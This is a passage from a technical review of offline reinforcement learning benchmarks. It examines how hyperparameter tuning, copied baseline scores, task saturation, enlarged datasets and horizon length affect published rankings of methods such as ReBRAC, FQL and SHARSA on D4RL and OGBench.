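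The rule takes less compute than tuning on every task, and it limits how far a researcher can fit the settings to one goal. It is weaker than D4RL's split in two ways. First, all five tasks share the same robot, layout and recordings, and differ only in the goal and its rewards. A setting that suits the recordings on the default task will probably suit them on the other four, so those tasks test little beyond a change of goal. Second, the default task stays in the average, so a fifth of the published score comes from the task used for tuning. Researchers could easily leave it out, since the papers already list each task separately.

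Papers also reuse baseline scores and settings from earlier work. *Q-Flow* took its offline baseline scores from earlier publications and ran new experiments only for its offline-to-online comparisons. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports its own method's scores with decimals and a spread, but most baseline scores as whole numbers without a spread. On the five single-block tasks, those whole numbers average 83 for IQL, 91 for ReBRAC and 96 for FQL, the same figures that Park and colleagues published a year earlier. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adopts FQL's recommended settings and baseline configurations.

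Researchers have good reason to copy published baseline scores. If they rerun a competing method themselves, they may run it badly, by accident or for lack of interest, whereas the published score comes from people who had no stake in the newer method. Copying also saves hundreds of training runs. But it keeps each baseline at the settings of its first run on the benchmark. Park and colleagues also had a stake in that first comparison, because FQL was the new method in it.

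### What retuning did to ReBRAC

While developing their method GFP, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues noticed that a few settings that papers treat as details had large effects. In *Guided Flow Policy* (December 2025), they gave these settings suitable values for each environment and reran two older baselines, ReBRAC and FQL. The table shows the average success rate over each dataset's five tasks before and after retuning.

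| Dataset | What changed | ReBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-navigate | larger discount factor | 81 → 95.9 | 79 → 88.1 |
| humanoidmaze-large-navigate | larger discount factor | 2 → 12.9 | 4 → 6.5 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | larger batches | 26 → 33.2 | 9 → 16.3 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | ReBRAC's critic rule | 22 → 59.2 | 58 |
| antsoccer-arena-navigate | ReBRAC's critic rule | 0 → 55.9 | 60 |
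| cube-double-play | ReBRAC's critic rule | 12 → 12.6 | 29 |
| scene-play | ReBRAC's critic rule | 41 → 41.6 | 56 |
| puzzle-4x4-play | ReBRAC's critic rule | 14 → 17.1 | 17 |

The discount factor rose to 0.995 in the large AntMaze and to 0.999 in the large HumanoidMaze. The gain is consistent with the earlier calculation for distant goals. The "critic rule" is how an algorithm combines the estimates of two critics it trains side by side. ReBRAC normally uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimates. FQL uses the average on these tasks, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues gave ReBRAC the same rule.

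In the original comparison on AntSoccer, FQL scored 60 and ReBRAC scored 0. After one change to ReBRAC's critic, the gap was 4 points. Over the usual 50 tasks, FQL originally averaged 43.8 and ReBRAC 31.0. With the new scores, the averages are 45.7 and 44.0, so FQL's lead shrinks from 12.8 points to 1.7. The remaining lead comes from the arm tasks, where the new critic rule hardly helped ReBRAC and FQL's more flexible policy may well be a real advantage.

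The retuning also shrinks GFP's lead over ReBRAC. GFP averages 51.8 on the same 50 tasks, about 21 points above the published ReBRAC scores and 8 above the retuned ones. A paper that copied the published baseline scores could have reported the 21-point lead with every number in its tables correct.

The new comparison is fairer than the old one but still favours GFP somewhat. On the usual ten datasets, IQL's scores are still the published ones, so IQL did not benefit from the new discount factors. GFP can also use a more cautious training target for the critic, an option the baselines lack, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues switched it on only in the environments where it raised the score. On the two-block tasks, it raised GFP's score from about 28 to 47.2. FQL scores 29 on those tasks, so GFP's whole advantage there depends on a choice made after seeing results in the test simulator.

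The search for settings used four seeds, and the final scores used eight different ones. This was a useful precaution, because a setting that won the search through a lucky seed would lose that advantage in the final scores. But the settings were still tuned on the simulator, and the project took about 15,000 runs in total. Park and colleagues had described FQL as easy to tune, with α as its only major hyperparameter. The table suggests that the discount factor and batch size are also major hyperparameters, at least in the mazes.

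### 160,000 training runs

The largest test of how tuning affects rankings is a September 2026 study by Omi and colleagues, who trained 162,864 policies using nearly a million GPU hours. They used 114 datasets in Minari's format, half for continuous control and half for Atari games, and no OGBench data. They tested ten algorithms, including BCQ, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and Decision Transformer. The other five only imitate the recorded behavior: plain behavioral cloning, a version that clones only the better recordings, and three recent methods from robotics.

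For nearly every pair of algorithm and dataset, the study tested about 200 settings, some chosen at random and the rest by a search program that concentrates on promising regions. It scored the final policy of each run over 100 episodes. In its normalised scores, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return of the recordings, so the scale differs from D4RL's.

To see what tuning changes, they also ran each of five algorithms from its original code, with the settings its developers recommended or those for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs cover, the tuned versions scored much higher. BCQ was ahead of IQL with the recommended settings but behind it after tuning, on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

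The number of tuning trials needed depends on whether the researcher wants good settings or a reliable ranking of algorithms. On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search long enough to find good settings may therefore still rank the wrong algorithm first. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, although scores continued to rise.

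Omi and colleagues also found that scores differed more between settings than between seeds with the same settings for 92% of the pairs, or 83% after they removed extreme settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running eight seeds of a baseline therefore makes its score more precise but does not correct for badly chosen settings.

### Which algorithm won, and where

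ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time and does not use rewards, came first on both measures in the final ranking for continuous control. It also led in AntMaze, where it scored 0.745 on the large maze's play data, compared with 0.007 for plain cloning. That result adds to the doubts about whether D4RL's mazes require value estimates. BCQ led on Point Maze, Decision Transformer on Adroit and ACT on Kitchen, while IQL had the highest interquartile mean on locomotion and similar tasks. On Atari, cloning the better recordings came first and plain cloning second.

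Cloning ranked in the middle on continuous control, though earlier comparisons had often placed it near the bottom. CQL came last in continuous control but third on Atari. Because CQL's developers had reported much better results, Omi and colleagues ran the original code on their own data and got scores similar to those from their implementation. They conclude that a faulty implementation is unlikely and that CQL is very sensitive to its settings and data. The reimplementation by Jackson and colleagues also suggests this sensitivity. It scores 103.0 on hopper-medium-replay but 7.6 on hopper-medium, where the robomimic library's version scores 59.2.

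These rankings have the same problem that the study examines. Each algorithm's score on a dataset is the average of its best quarter of settings, and finding that quarter takes about 200 policies and 20,000 test episodes in the target environment. The rankings therefore describe how the algorithms perform for someone with unlimited access to a simulator. Their strength is that all the algorithms had the same advantage.

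Even with equal tuning, the top-ranked algorithm can depend on the choice of datasets. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets and ranked the algorithms on each subset.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner on both measures |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the share was still about 10%. On some random subsets of 10 to 12 datasets, ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ won by a clear margin. Many D4RL papers report on 9 to 15 datasets, so a researcher who chose them after seeing the results could have picked a favourable set. A researcher using a standard set could also get an unrepresentative winner by chance.

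### Which settings mattered

For each algorithm and environment, Omi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each setting and the score. In continuous control, an algorithm's three most influential settings typically accounted for 54% to 78% of the total correlation, but the top three often differed between environments.

| Algorithm | Most influential setting, continuous control |
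|---|---|
| BCQ | discount factor |
| CQL | threshold in the conservative penalty |
| ReBRAC | strength of the actor's cloning term |
| Decision Transformer | size of the network's layers |
| Diffusion Policy | number of diffusion steps |
| ACT and VQ-BeT | learning rate |

On Atari, the learning rate was the largest source of variation for every algorithm. A researcher who tunes only the learning rate and similar training settings would therefore do reasonably well on Atari but miss the main source of variation for several of the methods common on D4RL. ReBRAC's row matches common practice, since most papers on similar methods tune the cloning term.

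A rank correlation detects settings for which raising the value consistently raises or lowers the score. If the best value lies in the middle of the range, scores rise and then fall, and the correlation can be close to zero even if the setting matters a lot. Penalty strength and IQL's expectile could both behave this way. The list is therefore good evidence that the named settings matter, but it could have missed others that matter too. Omi and colleagues found that the leading settings stayed the same when they left out runs near the edges of the search ranges.

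### The case for tuning online

The best argument for online tuning is that it measures how good a policy an algorithm can produce from the data with suitable settings, separately from how a user can find those settings without a simulator. If a benchmark tested both together, a good algorithm would score low whenever the method for choosing settings made a mistake. Researchers can instead compare algorithms by tuning each one thoroughly in the simulator, and work on selection separately.

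Earlier work on selection assumed that training many policies is affordable and that testing them is the bottleneck. Omi and colleagues argue that this still holds where trials are dangerous or expensive, but not always for large robot policies. These can now have billions of parameters, and training thirty versions of one may cost far more than trying each on a robot in a laboratory. In that case the number of training runs is the main limit, and a rule against test episodes would save little.

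Both arguments hold only if the methods are tuned equally, which is seldom true of published scores. They also fail where a bad trial does harm. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov take a middle position, arguing that the right tuning budget depends on the problem and the resources available, so a paper should report scores for several budgets. Omi and colleagues ask researchers to publish their search ranges, search procedure, number of trials and rule for choosing the final settings. Either practice would let readers see, without new experiments, whether the new method had more attempts than the old ones.

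### Choosing a policy without the simulator

The strict version of offline learning needs a way to rank trained policies from recordings alone. Importance sampling is too unreliable over long episodes. The usual alternative is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic for one fixed policy. The critic's target for each recorded step is the reward plus the discounted value of the action the policy would take next. The user then ranks the policies by the values their critics assign to the starting states. The estimates do not have to be accurate as long as their order is right. But the policy's next action may be missing from the data, so these estimates can also have extrapolation error. Fitted Q evaluation also has its own hyperparameters.

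In an encouraging early test from 2020, described by Omi and colleagues, Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies with three algorithms on ten control tasks and found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank them without new interaction with the environment. Jackson and colleagues point out that the three algorithms were cloning and two critic-based methods that newer ones have since outperformed, so the result may not extend to current methods. They also discuss a proposal by Smith and colleagues to calibrate such estimates with policies of known quality. The method requires having such policies and was tested only on D4RL's locomotion tasks.

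Konyushova and colleagues combine the two approaches by starting with the offline ranking and then using a bandit algorithm to allocate a few real trials. This suits users who can run some trials but not hundreds.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several offline selection methods by the gap between the best policy each one picked and the best one available. The order of the methods changed with the budget, as the order of the algorithms had. Action difference, a simple measure, did reasonably well across environments, datasets and levels of skill in the data. At small budgets, however, when a user most needs help, picking policies at random was often competitive. Someone who can try only one CQL policy trained on the NeoRL Hopper data, and picks it at random, should expect a return of about 1,773, whereas the usual way of reporting gives 2,832.

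## Ceilings and remaining room for improvement

A task is *saturated* when good methods all score so near its ceiling that it no longer shows which is better, even if they are equally tuned. OGBench's single-block task is saturated. FQL scored 96% there in early 2025, and the best newer methods score 97% to 99%. If two methods each have eight seeds with a spread of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is also about 2 points, so these scores don't show which method is best.

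Another sign of saturation is that an old method catches up after retuning. ReBRAC's published score on OGBench's 3x3 puzzle was 21%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* reports a second ReBRAC run with a newly tuned cloning term and the design choices of its own method, UHM. This run scored 90%, against 99% for UHM. The larger 4x4 puzzle still separates methods. Retuned ReBRAC scored 1% there, down from 14%, while the best method in that comparison scored 78%.

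A score of 100 isn't always the ceiling. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, 100 is the return of a particular SAC agent, and nobody knows the highest possible return. Evidence that scores there have saturated has to come from new methods failing to improve on earlier ones over several years. Like a saturated task, a task where every method scores 0 doesn't distinguish between methods, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

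### D4RL after six years

In 2020, CQL had the best scores on D4RL's two antmaze-large datasets, reaching the goal in 15.8% and 14.9% of attempts. HIQL, a 2023 method, reached it in 87% of attempts on both when Park and colleagues ran it for the original OGBench paper. HIQL had the advantage of goal-conditioned training, but both policies had to make the same walk through the maze.

Methods that learn from D4RL's rewards have also improved, though not recently. In *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence*, Mu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list average normalised scores for several generations of methods, including their own, DROL.

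| Method | Year | AntMaze (6 datasets) | Adroit (12 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | 17 | 48 |
| IQL | 2021 | 57 | 53 |
| ReBRAC | 2023 | 78 | 59 |
| FQL | 2025 | 84 | 52 |
| DeFlow | 2026 | 83 | 52 |
| DROL, tuned | 2026 | 81 | 52 |

On AntMaze, the three newest methods score within 3 points of each other, with spreads of 2 to 6 points. On Adroit, the best score comes from 2023, and behavior cloning is only 11 points behind it. Most Adroit datasets are at either the ceiling or the floor, so an average near 50 doesn't mean that the tasks are half solved. For example, a policy that scored 100 on the four expert datasets, 70 on the human and cloned pen datasets, and 0 on the other six would average 45.

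*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* describes D4RL as saturated as of 2024, and supports this with citations but no scores of its own. Published scores support the claim for totals and averages. For example, CSDG and ANQ nearly tie in the locomotion total.

Some individual datasets still separate methods clearly. Scores for CSDG and its rivals differ widely on antmaze-large-play and hopper-random, and CSDG's 56.1 in the large maze is still well below HIQL's 87. The starting set that Jackson and colleagues recommend, which includes the human pen data, also separated their ten algorithms. Results on the large mazes, the random recordings and the human pen data are therefore more informative than a total over all of D4RL. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that D4RL is still the standard suite for offline continuous control, so many papers still publish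 the totals.

### The usual OGBench tasks at the end of 2026

No paper tests all the recent methods under one protocol, so the table below gives the best score for each of the usual ten datasets from three 2026 papers: the UHM paper, Mu and colleagues, and *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* by Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026). Each score is an average over the five single-task goals, and the table excludes runs on enlarged datasets.

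| Dataset | FQL, early 2025 | Best in the 2026 tables |
|---|---|---|
| cube-single-play | 96 | 99 (MAC) |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 30 | 100 (SQAM, TRQAM, DSRL) |
| scene-play | 56 | 97 (MAC) |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 58 | 95 (UHM) |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 79 | 93 (DTD(λ)) |
| cube-double-play | 29 | 81 (TRQAM) |
| puzzle-4x4-play | 17 | 78 (MAC) |
| antsoccer-arena-navigate | 60 | 69 (SORL) |
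| humanoidmaze-large-navigate | 4 | 54 (SQAM) |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 9 | 52 (DTD(λ)) |

Four of the ten datasets are close to saturation: the single block, the 3x3 puzzle, the medium HumanoidMaze and the large AntMaze. In the large AntMaze, at least five recent methods score between 89% and 93%, and ReBRAC reached 95.9% after Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues gave it a larger discount factor. Scene looks nearly solved in the table only because of MAC, which learns a model of the environment and scores sequences of actions. The other five datasets leave between 19 and 48 percentage points for improvement.

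The best scores in the table average 82%, but they come from seven methods chosen in hindsight. The best single method with a published average on these 50 tasks appears to be ReBRAC-v2, with 74.8%, up from FQL's 43.8% in 2025.

Because scores are averaged over five goals, a method that never reaches some of them can plateau at a score that looks like a ceiling. DSRL, TRQAM and SQAM score 80 ± 0, 79 ± 1 and 79 ± 0 on Scene, probably because they reach four of the goals every time and never reach the fifth. MAC's 97% on the same task shows that the data are good enough for all five. On the 4x5 puzzle, two methods tested by Zheng and colleagues score 20 ± 0, which suggests that they reach only one of the five goals.

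*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score for each goal. Its method, ALBUM, scores 96%, 78%, 39%, 93% and 1% on the five goals of the 3x3 puzzle. In the large HumanoidMaze, all eleven methods in its table score 0 on the second goal. SQAM scores 54% in that maze, so it must succeed on at least three goals. Much of the recent gain there therefore comes from goals that earlier methods rarely reached.

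A result on one goal can also make a task look closer to solved than it is. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* reports 86% for the method floq on the default goal of the giant AntMaze. Zheng and colleagues ran floq on all five goals and report 29 ± 24. Different settings may explain some of the gap.

### The hardest versions

The next table shows how scores on the harder tasks change as the dataset grows. "GC" marks goal-conditioned methods, which solve a different problem from the reward-based ones. The Cube and Puzzle scores in the first column come from Zheng and colleagues, who probably used the original dataset sizes.

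| Task | Original size | 10 million steps | 100 million or 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-giant | 12 (HIQL, GC) | 46 (DTD(λ)) | 93 (DCRL, GC, 1 billion) |
| cube-triple | 17 (VAST) | 72 (SQAM) | – |
| cube-quadruple | 1 (VAST) | 16 (UHM) | 54 (SQAM) and 74 (SHARSA, GC), both 100 million |
| puzzle-4x5 | 20 (VAST) | 17 (GHM) | 100 (DCRL, GC, 1 billion) |
| puzzle-4x6 | 8 (VAST) | 11 (UHM) | 87 (DCRL, GC, 1 billion) |
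| cube-octuple (eight blocks) | – | – | 15 (SHARSA, GC, 1 billion) |

*Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the original dataset sizes as 3 million steps for the three-block Cube task and the 4x5 puzzle, and 5 million for the four-block Cube task and the 4x6 puzzle. At those sizes, scores on all the Cube and Puzzle tasks in the table are near zero. VAST's 8% on the largest puzzle has a spread of 17, so most of its seeds probably scored close to 0. With ten million steps, only the three-block Cube task and the giant HumanoidMaze have scores well above zero. The high scores on the two large puzzles require a billion steps.

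### The 2025 horizon study

The billion-step datasets come from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all four creators of OGBench. They asked whether existing offline algorithms could solve hard tasks if given enough data. Using OGBench's own scripts, they recorded up to a billion steps for each of three of its hardest environments (the giant HumanoidMaze and the 4x5 and 4x6 puzzles) and for a new version of Cube with eight blocks. In the arm tasks, that makes about a million recordings containing ten million separate movements, such as moving a block or pressing a button.

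The study simplified the tasks so that failures could be attributed to the algorithm. The policy received exact coordinates instead of images, and the goal contained only the values relevant to the task. Some test goals that might need behaviour beyond the data were removed. As a check on the data, the study showed that the algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data made by the same scripts. It used four seeds and 5 million training steps per run, five times as many steps as the original benchmark.

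Park and colleagues trained flow cloning, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC (SAC with a cloning term) on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps. None of the four solved all the tasks, and all scored 0 on the eight-block task. Scores often stopped rising far below 100%. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, helped on some tasks but still failed on the eight-block task. Nine further experiments on settings such as the learning rate, batch size and network type brought no broad improvement.

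Their explanation is the *horizon*, the number of steps between an action and its result. Bootstrapping passes value back from the goal one step at a time, and every step can add an error. If each target is 0.1 too high and there is no discounting, the errors add up to 300 over the 3,000 steps of the giant HumanoidMaze. A critic that uses *n-step returns* adds up n recorded rewards before it uses its own estimate. With n = 25, it bootstraps about 120 times over the same distance, and the errors add up to 12.

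This idea was tested on a toy problem, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, which ruled out extrapolation error. One-step and 64-step Q-learning fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values, and its error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

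A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, because the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues therefore built SHARSA, which shortens both horizons. It samples several subgoals some steps ahead from a cloned flow policy, selects the one that a critic for the behaviour policy rates highest, and uses a second cloned policy to choose actions that lead to it. Only SHARSA and a variant of it scored well above 0 on all four tasks, and no method mastered all four.

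The study shows most of its results as curves. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, which introduces DCRL, has since tabulated success rates on the same four tasks with a billion steps, and on a four-block task with 100 million steps.

| Method | HumanoidMaze giant | Puzzle 4x5 | Puzzle 4x6 | Four blocks | Eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
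| One-step critic (TD) | 3 | 19 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| n-step critic (TD-n) | 78 | 92 | 53 | 21 | 0 |
| HIQL | 25 | 12 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| SHARSA | 42 | 90 | 55 | 74 | 15 |
| DCRL | 93 | 100 | 87 | 37 | 5 |

The n-step critic accounts for most of the progress in the maze and the puzzles, which supports Park and colleagues' explanation. But it adds only 1 point with four blocks, where HIQL and SHARSA, the two methods that use subgoals, score much higher. The block tasks have shorter horizons than the giant maze, and the DCRL paper acknowledges that the horizon alone can't explain why they are difficult.

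DCRL reduces bootstrapping further by repeatedly halving a recorded segment and learning the values of short pieces before those of long ones. For a 3,000-step segment that starts from 25-step pieces, a value passes through 7 updates in sequence instead of about 120. Training the long segments first cut success in the giant HumanoidMaze from 93% to 18%. DCRL's lead over TRL, the most similar method, is less certain, because the paper reports 79% success for TRL on that task in one table and 54% in another.

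Using a billion steps of data also changes what the puzzles test. Each movement in these recordings takes about 100 steps, so the original 3 million steps for the 4x5 puzzle contain roughly 30,000 button presses, on a board with about a million patterns. A billion steps contain ten million presses, enough to visit most patterns several times. On the 4x6 board, the recordings could cover at most about 0.3% of patterns before and 60% with a billion steps. Park and colleagues state that they wanted nearly unlimited data, but DCRL's 100% on the 4x5 board is no longer evidence of the combinatorial generalisation that the original puzzle required.

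### Different data under the same name

Enlarged datasets now appear in comparisons beside the original ones. In the paper by Dong and colleagues, four of the ten datasets are larger than the originals:

- For three blocks and the 4x4 puzzle, they use the first 10 of the 100 files in OGBench's official 100-million-step release.
- For four blocks, they use all 100 million steps.
- For the giant AntMaze, OGBench offers no dataset of ten million steps. They use one that the developers of TRQAM generated with OGBench's scripts.

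The script and settings for the AntMaze data are official, but the recordings are not, so scores can be compared safely only between methods trained on the same files. The UHM paper uses 10 million steps of data for its "long-horizon" tasks but lists them under the same short names as the original datasets, such as cube-triple-play. If its 56% for three blocks is higher than a score from the original 3 million steps, the difference may come from the data rather than the method.

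Papers that report results on "50 OGBench tasks" also no longer all use the same 50. Dong and colleagues drop AntSoccer and the single-block Cube environment from the usual set and add the Cube environments with three and four blocks. Zheng and colleagues drop AntSoccer, both HumanoidMazes and the 3x3 puzzle, and add the four hardest Cube and Puzzle environments. SQAM averages 75% on Dong and colleagues' selection, VAST about 43% on Zheng and colleagues' selection, and UHM 55% on the usual 50. Because the tasks differ, these averages can't be used to rank the three methods.

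Baseline scores also differ between papers. Dong and colleagues list 38% for FQL in the large AntMaze, on a dataset of the original size. The original FQL paper reported 79%, Zheng and colleagues got 82%, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues reached 88.1% by retuning. In the giant AntMaze, FQL scores 2% with ten million steps, lower than its original 9% with one million. Dong and colleagues took these baseline runs from the TRQAM paper, which had adopted settings from an earlier comparison. SQAM's lead over TRQAM, which has the highest baseline average, is better evidence than its lead over FQL.

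Their list of dataset sizes also gives 1 million steps for both HumanoidMaze datasets, but OGBench's own have at least 2 million. They say they use official data except where noted, so this is probably a mistake in the list.

### What raised the scores

Most new methods change several things at once, but some comparisons isolate one cause.

**n-step returns** help most in the mazes. When Zheng and colleagues gave FQL five-step returns, its score in the giant AntMaze rose from 11% to 37%, but its score with two blocks fell from 30% to 4%, and the average over their six basic environments hardly changed. DTD(λ), a related method in the UHM paper, blends returns of many lengths along the recordings. It averages 52% on the usual 50 tasks, against 35% for its one-step version. On 25 tasks with noisy or exploratory data, both average 23%. In such data, later bad actions lower the return credited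 to a good first action, as in the four-by-four grid of Zheng and colleagues.

UHM avoids this problem by learning a model that predicts where its own policy would be n steps later, and it averages 39% on those 25 tasks. The model hurts performance in the giant HumanoidMaze, where UHM scores 10% and DTD(λ) scores 46%.

Action chunking means that the policy outputs several actions at once and the critic scores the whole sequence. With two blocks, the chunking method QC scored 67%, while FQL with five-step returns scored 4%. Both critics look ahead a fixed number of steps, so horizon length can't explain the gap. The n-step critic credits the outcome of several recorded actions to the first one, while the chunked critic credits it to all of them. In the large AntMaze, however, QC scored 6% and ordinary FQL scored 82%. A sequence of five actions consists of 25 numbers for the arm and 40 for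 the ant. The ant also has to keep its balance during the sequence without being able to react.

Expressive policies explain less of the rise in scores than the names of the new methods suggest. UHM's policy outputs a single action per state, like TD3+BC's, yet it beats FQL's flow policy by 11 points on average. FQL still scores higher in AntSoccer (60% to 26%) and Scene (56% to 43%), where representing several good actions may well matter. During training, DROL proposes K actions for each state and updates only the one closest to the recorded action, so that different proposals can specialise. It scored 3% in the giant AntMaze with K = 16. When Mu and colleagues tuned K alone, they chose K = 1, which turns specialisation off, and the score rose to 45 ± 24%.

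Changes to the critic account for much of SQAM's advantage. SQAM starts from a cloned flow policy and adjusts it with an approximation of the update that TRQAM computes exactly, which takes less compute. It also adds a penalty, close to CQL's from 2020, that lowers the critic's estimate for the policy's own action relative to the recorded action. SQAM beats the best baseline by 18 to 35 points on the four hardest datasets in its comparison. It scores 23 points below TRQAM with two blocks, where Dong and colleagues turned the penalty off because it lowered the score, and 14 points below on the 4x4 puzzle. Without the penalty, the approximation did poorly on three and four blocks, and other ways of restraining the critic helped less than the penalty did. Dong and colleagues suggest that critics now limit methods with flow policies more than policy updates do.

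**Extra computation at test time** usually means sampling several actions and taking the one the critic rates highest, without searching further ahead. The result depends on the critic. When Yao and colleagues gave three critics identical proposals from a frozen cloning policy, their own critic achieved more than twice the OGBench success rate of the other two. The UHM paper suggests that MAC scores near 0 in most of the mazes because this kind of selection fails when actions have many dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation, since IFQL selects actions in the same way and scores 93% in the medium HumanoidMaze, where each action has 21 dimensions.

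More data helps some methods far more than others. In the giant HumanoidMaze, going from the original data to a billion steps raised HIQL from 12% to 25% and CRL from 3% to 62%, though CRL's spread of 42 suggests that some seeds failed. With four blocks, 100 million steps raised HIQL from 0% to 62% and IQL from 0% to 41%. These gains may overstate the effect of data alone, because the larger experiments probably also used the simplified goals. FQL, which bootstraps one step at a time, scored 0% with four blocks in Zheng and colleagues' tests and only 9% in Dong and colleagues' tests, even with 100 million steps and action chunking.

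## Do gains carry over to other tasks and to real robots?

Between early 2025 and 2026, the best average score for a single method on OGBench's usual 50 tasks rose from 43.8% to 74.8%. Someone who wants to control a different robot, or learn from a company's records, needs to know how much of that gain would carry over. When gains don't carry over, researchers say the field has overfitted to its benchmark, but they use "overfitted" for three different problems.

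A method's settings can fit particular tasks too closely, because researchers choose the cloning weight, discount factor and other settings by looking at scores on the task itself. If this is why a gain doesn't carry over, the method's score drops on a new task with the old settings and recovers after retuning. The method is still good, but a user without a simulator can't retune it.

Years of testing on the same recordings can also favour lucky methods. Suppose twenty equally good methods each get an average score with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 2.8 points above that method's true level, and people will remember that score. For comparison, *Q-Flow* leads its strongest rival by 2.7 points in one of its two OGBench comparisons. Methods can also adapt to unintended quirks of the recordings. If either effect has inflated the published leads,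 they should shrink on a fresh copy of the task made by the same script with new random numbers. Luck of this kind can't explain a rise of 31 points, though adaptation could explain part of it.

Finally, a suite can be too narrow. A method may be better at mazes and block stacking but no better at anything else. Retuning it won't make the gain carry over to other tasks, and testing it on a new copy of the maze won't reveal the problem. Evidence of this would be a change in the ranking of methods on tasks from outside the suite, after every method has had the same amount of tuning.

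### From locomotion to the rest of D4RL

The smallest test of whether gains carry over is moving from one D4RL domain to another, and model-based methods failed it badly. These methods train a network on the recordings to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on imagined steps from that network. Because the network is unreliable for unfamiliar actions, MOPO and MOReL lower the reward wherever it is uncertain, while COMBO applies CQL's penalty to imagined actions. All three had been tested only on the simulated running robots.

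Jackson and colleagues also ran the three algorithms on six D4RL datasets outside locomotion, using their protocol with a limited number of test episodes. On every dataset and at every number of episodes, all three ranked sixth or lower out of ten algorithms, and none beat behavioural cloning.

This seems to be at least partly because the settings, taken from each method's original paper, were tuned for locomotion. Jackson and colleagues also suspected the methods' policy learning, so they kept MOPO's model with its old settings and replaced its policy learning with ReBRAC's. The hybrid, MoBRAC, beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

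The code for these methods also includes the simulator's rule for ending an episode, such as the rule that decides when a robot has fallen. Jackson and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, but they call relying on it unrealistic and ask others to stop.

More recent results show the same gap. *VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares model-based methods on locomotion and on AntMaze. MOBILE averages 80.0 over twelve locomotion datasets, the best of the nine earlier methods in the paper's table, but scores 0 on all six AntMaze datasets. LEQ, another model-based method, leans towards the lower of its predicted returns over long imagined sequences, and it averages 61.0 on the same six. A learned model can therefore work in a maze, but a high locomotion score doesn't guarantee that it will.

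### From D4RL to OGBench

Park and colleagues tested ten methods on both D4RL and OGBench when they introduced FQL. The table shows seven of them, and its last column gives the average over the five arm datasets among the usual ten.

| Method | D4RL AntMaze | OGBench antmaze-large | D4RL Adroit | OGBench arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 17 | 11 | 48 | 3 |
| IQL | 57 | 53 | 53 | 27 |
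| ReBRAC | 78 | 81 | 59 | 36 |
| IDQL | 79 | 21 | 52 | 39 |
| SRPO | 74 | 11 | 51 | 26 |
| IFQL | 65 | 28 | 52 | 33 |
| FQL | 84 | 79 | 52 | 46 |

On D4RL's mazes, IDQL, ReBRAC and SRPO score within five points of each other. On OGBench's large maze, which has the same layout as D4RL's, ReBRAC scores 81, IDQL 21 and SRPO 11. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the two maze columns is 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

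Unequal tuning could explain some of this. The D4RL maze scores in the first five rows come from earlier papers, while Park and colleagues ran every method on OGBench themselves, so IDQL may have been tuned more carefully on D4RL. But IFQL, which also picks the best of several sampled actions, fell from 65 on D4RL to 28 on OGBench when Park and colleagues ran it on both. The change in data and goals probably hurts this way of choosing actions, whoever does the tuning.

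The two manipulation columns differ even more. Cloning is 4 points behind FQL on Adroit and 43 points behind on OGBench's arm tasks. Adroit's recordings show people or trained policies doing the task that the benchmark scores, so copying them works well, whereas OGBench's script moves random blocks and presses random buttons. A researcher who used only D4RL would conclude that estimating values hardly matters for manipulation.

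A method can carry over to new tasks but need different settings for them. Mu and colleagues take DROL's results on both suites as a sign that it isn't fitted only to OGBench, and with a fixed number of proposed actions, its D4RL scores stay close to FQL's. But the weight they put on the critic ranges from 0.03 in the ant mazes to 10 for the single block and the 4x4 puzzle. For the tuned version, they chose the number of proposals once for each OGBench environment but separately for each D4RL AntMaze dataset, because a number chosen on one of those datasets worked noticeably less well on the others.

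### NeoRL's cautious data

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) argue in *NeoRL* that benchmark data are unlike the records of a working plant. Operators stick to what they know, so the records contain little variety, and there may be few of them. The plant also behaves partly at random, and operators must check a new controller some other way before running it there.

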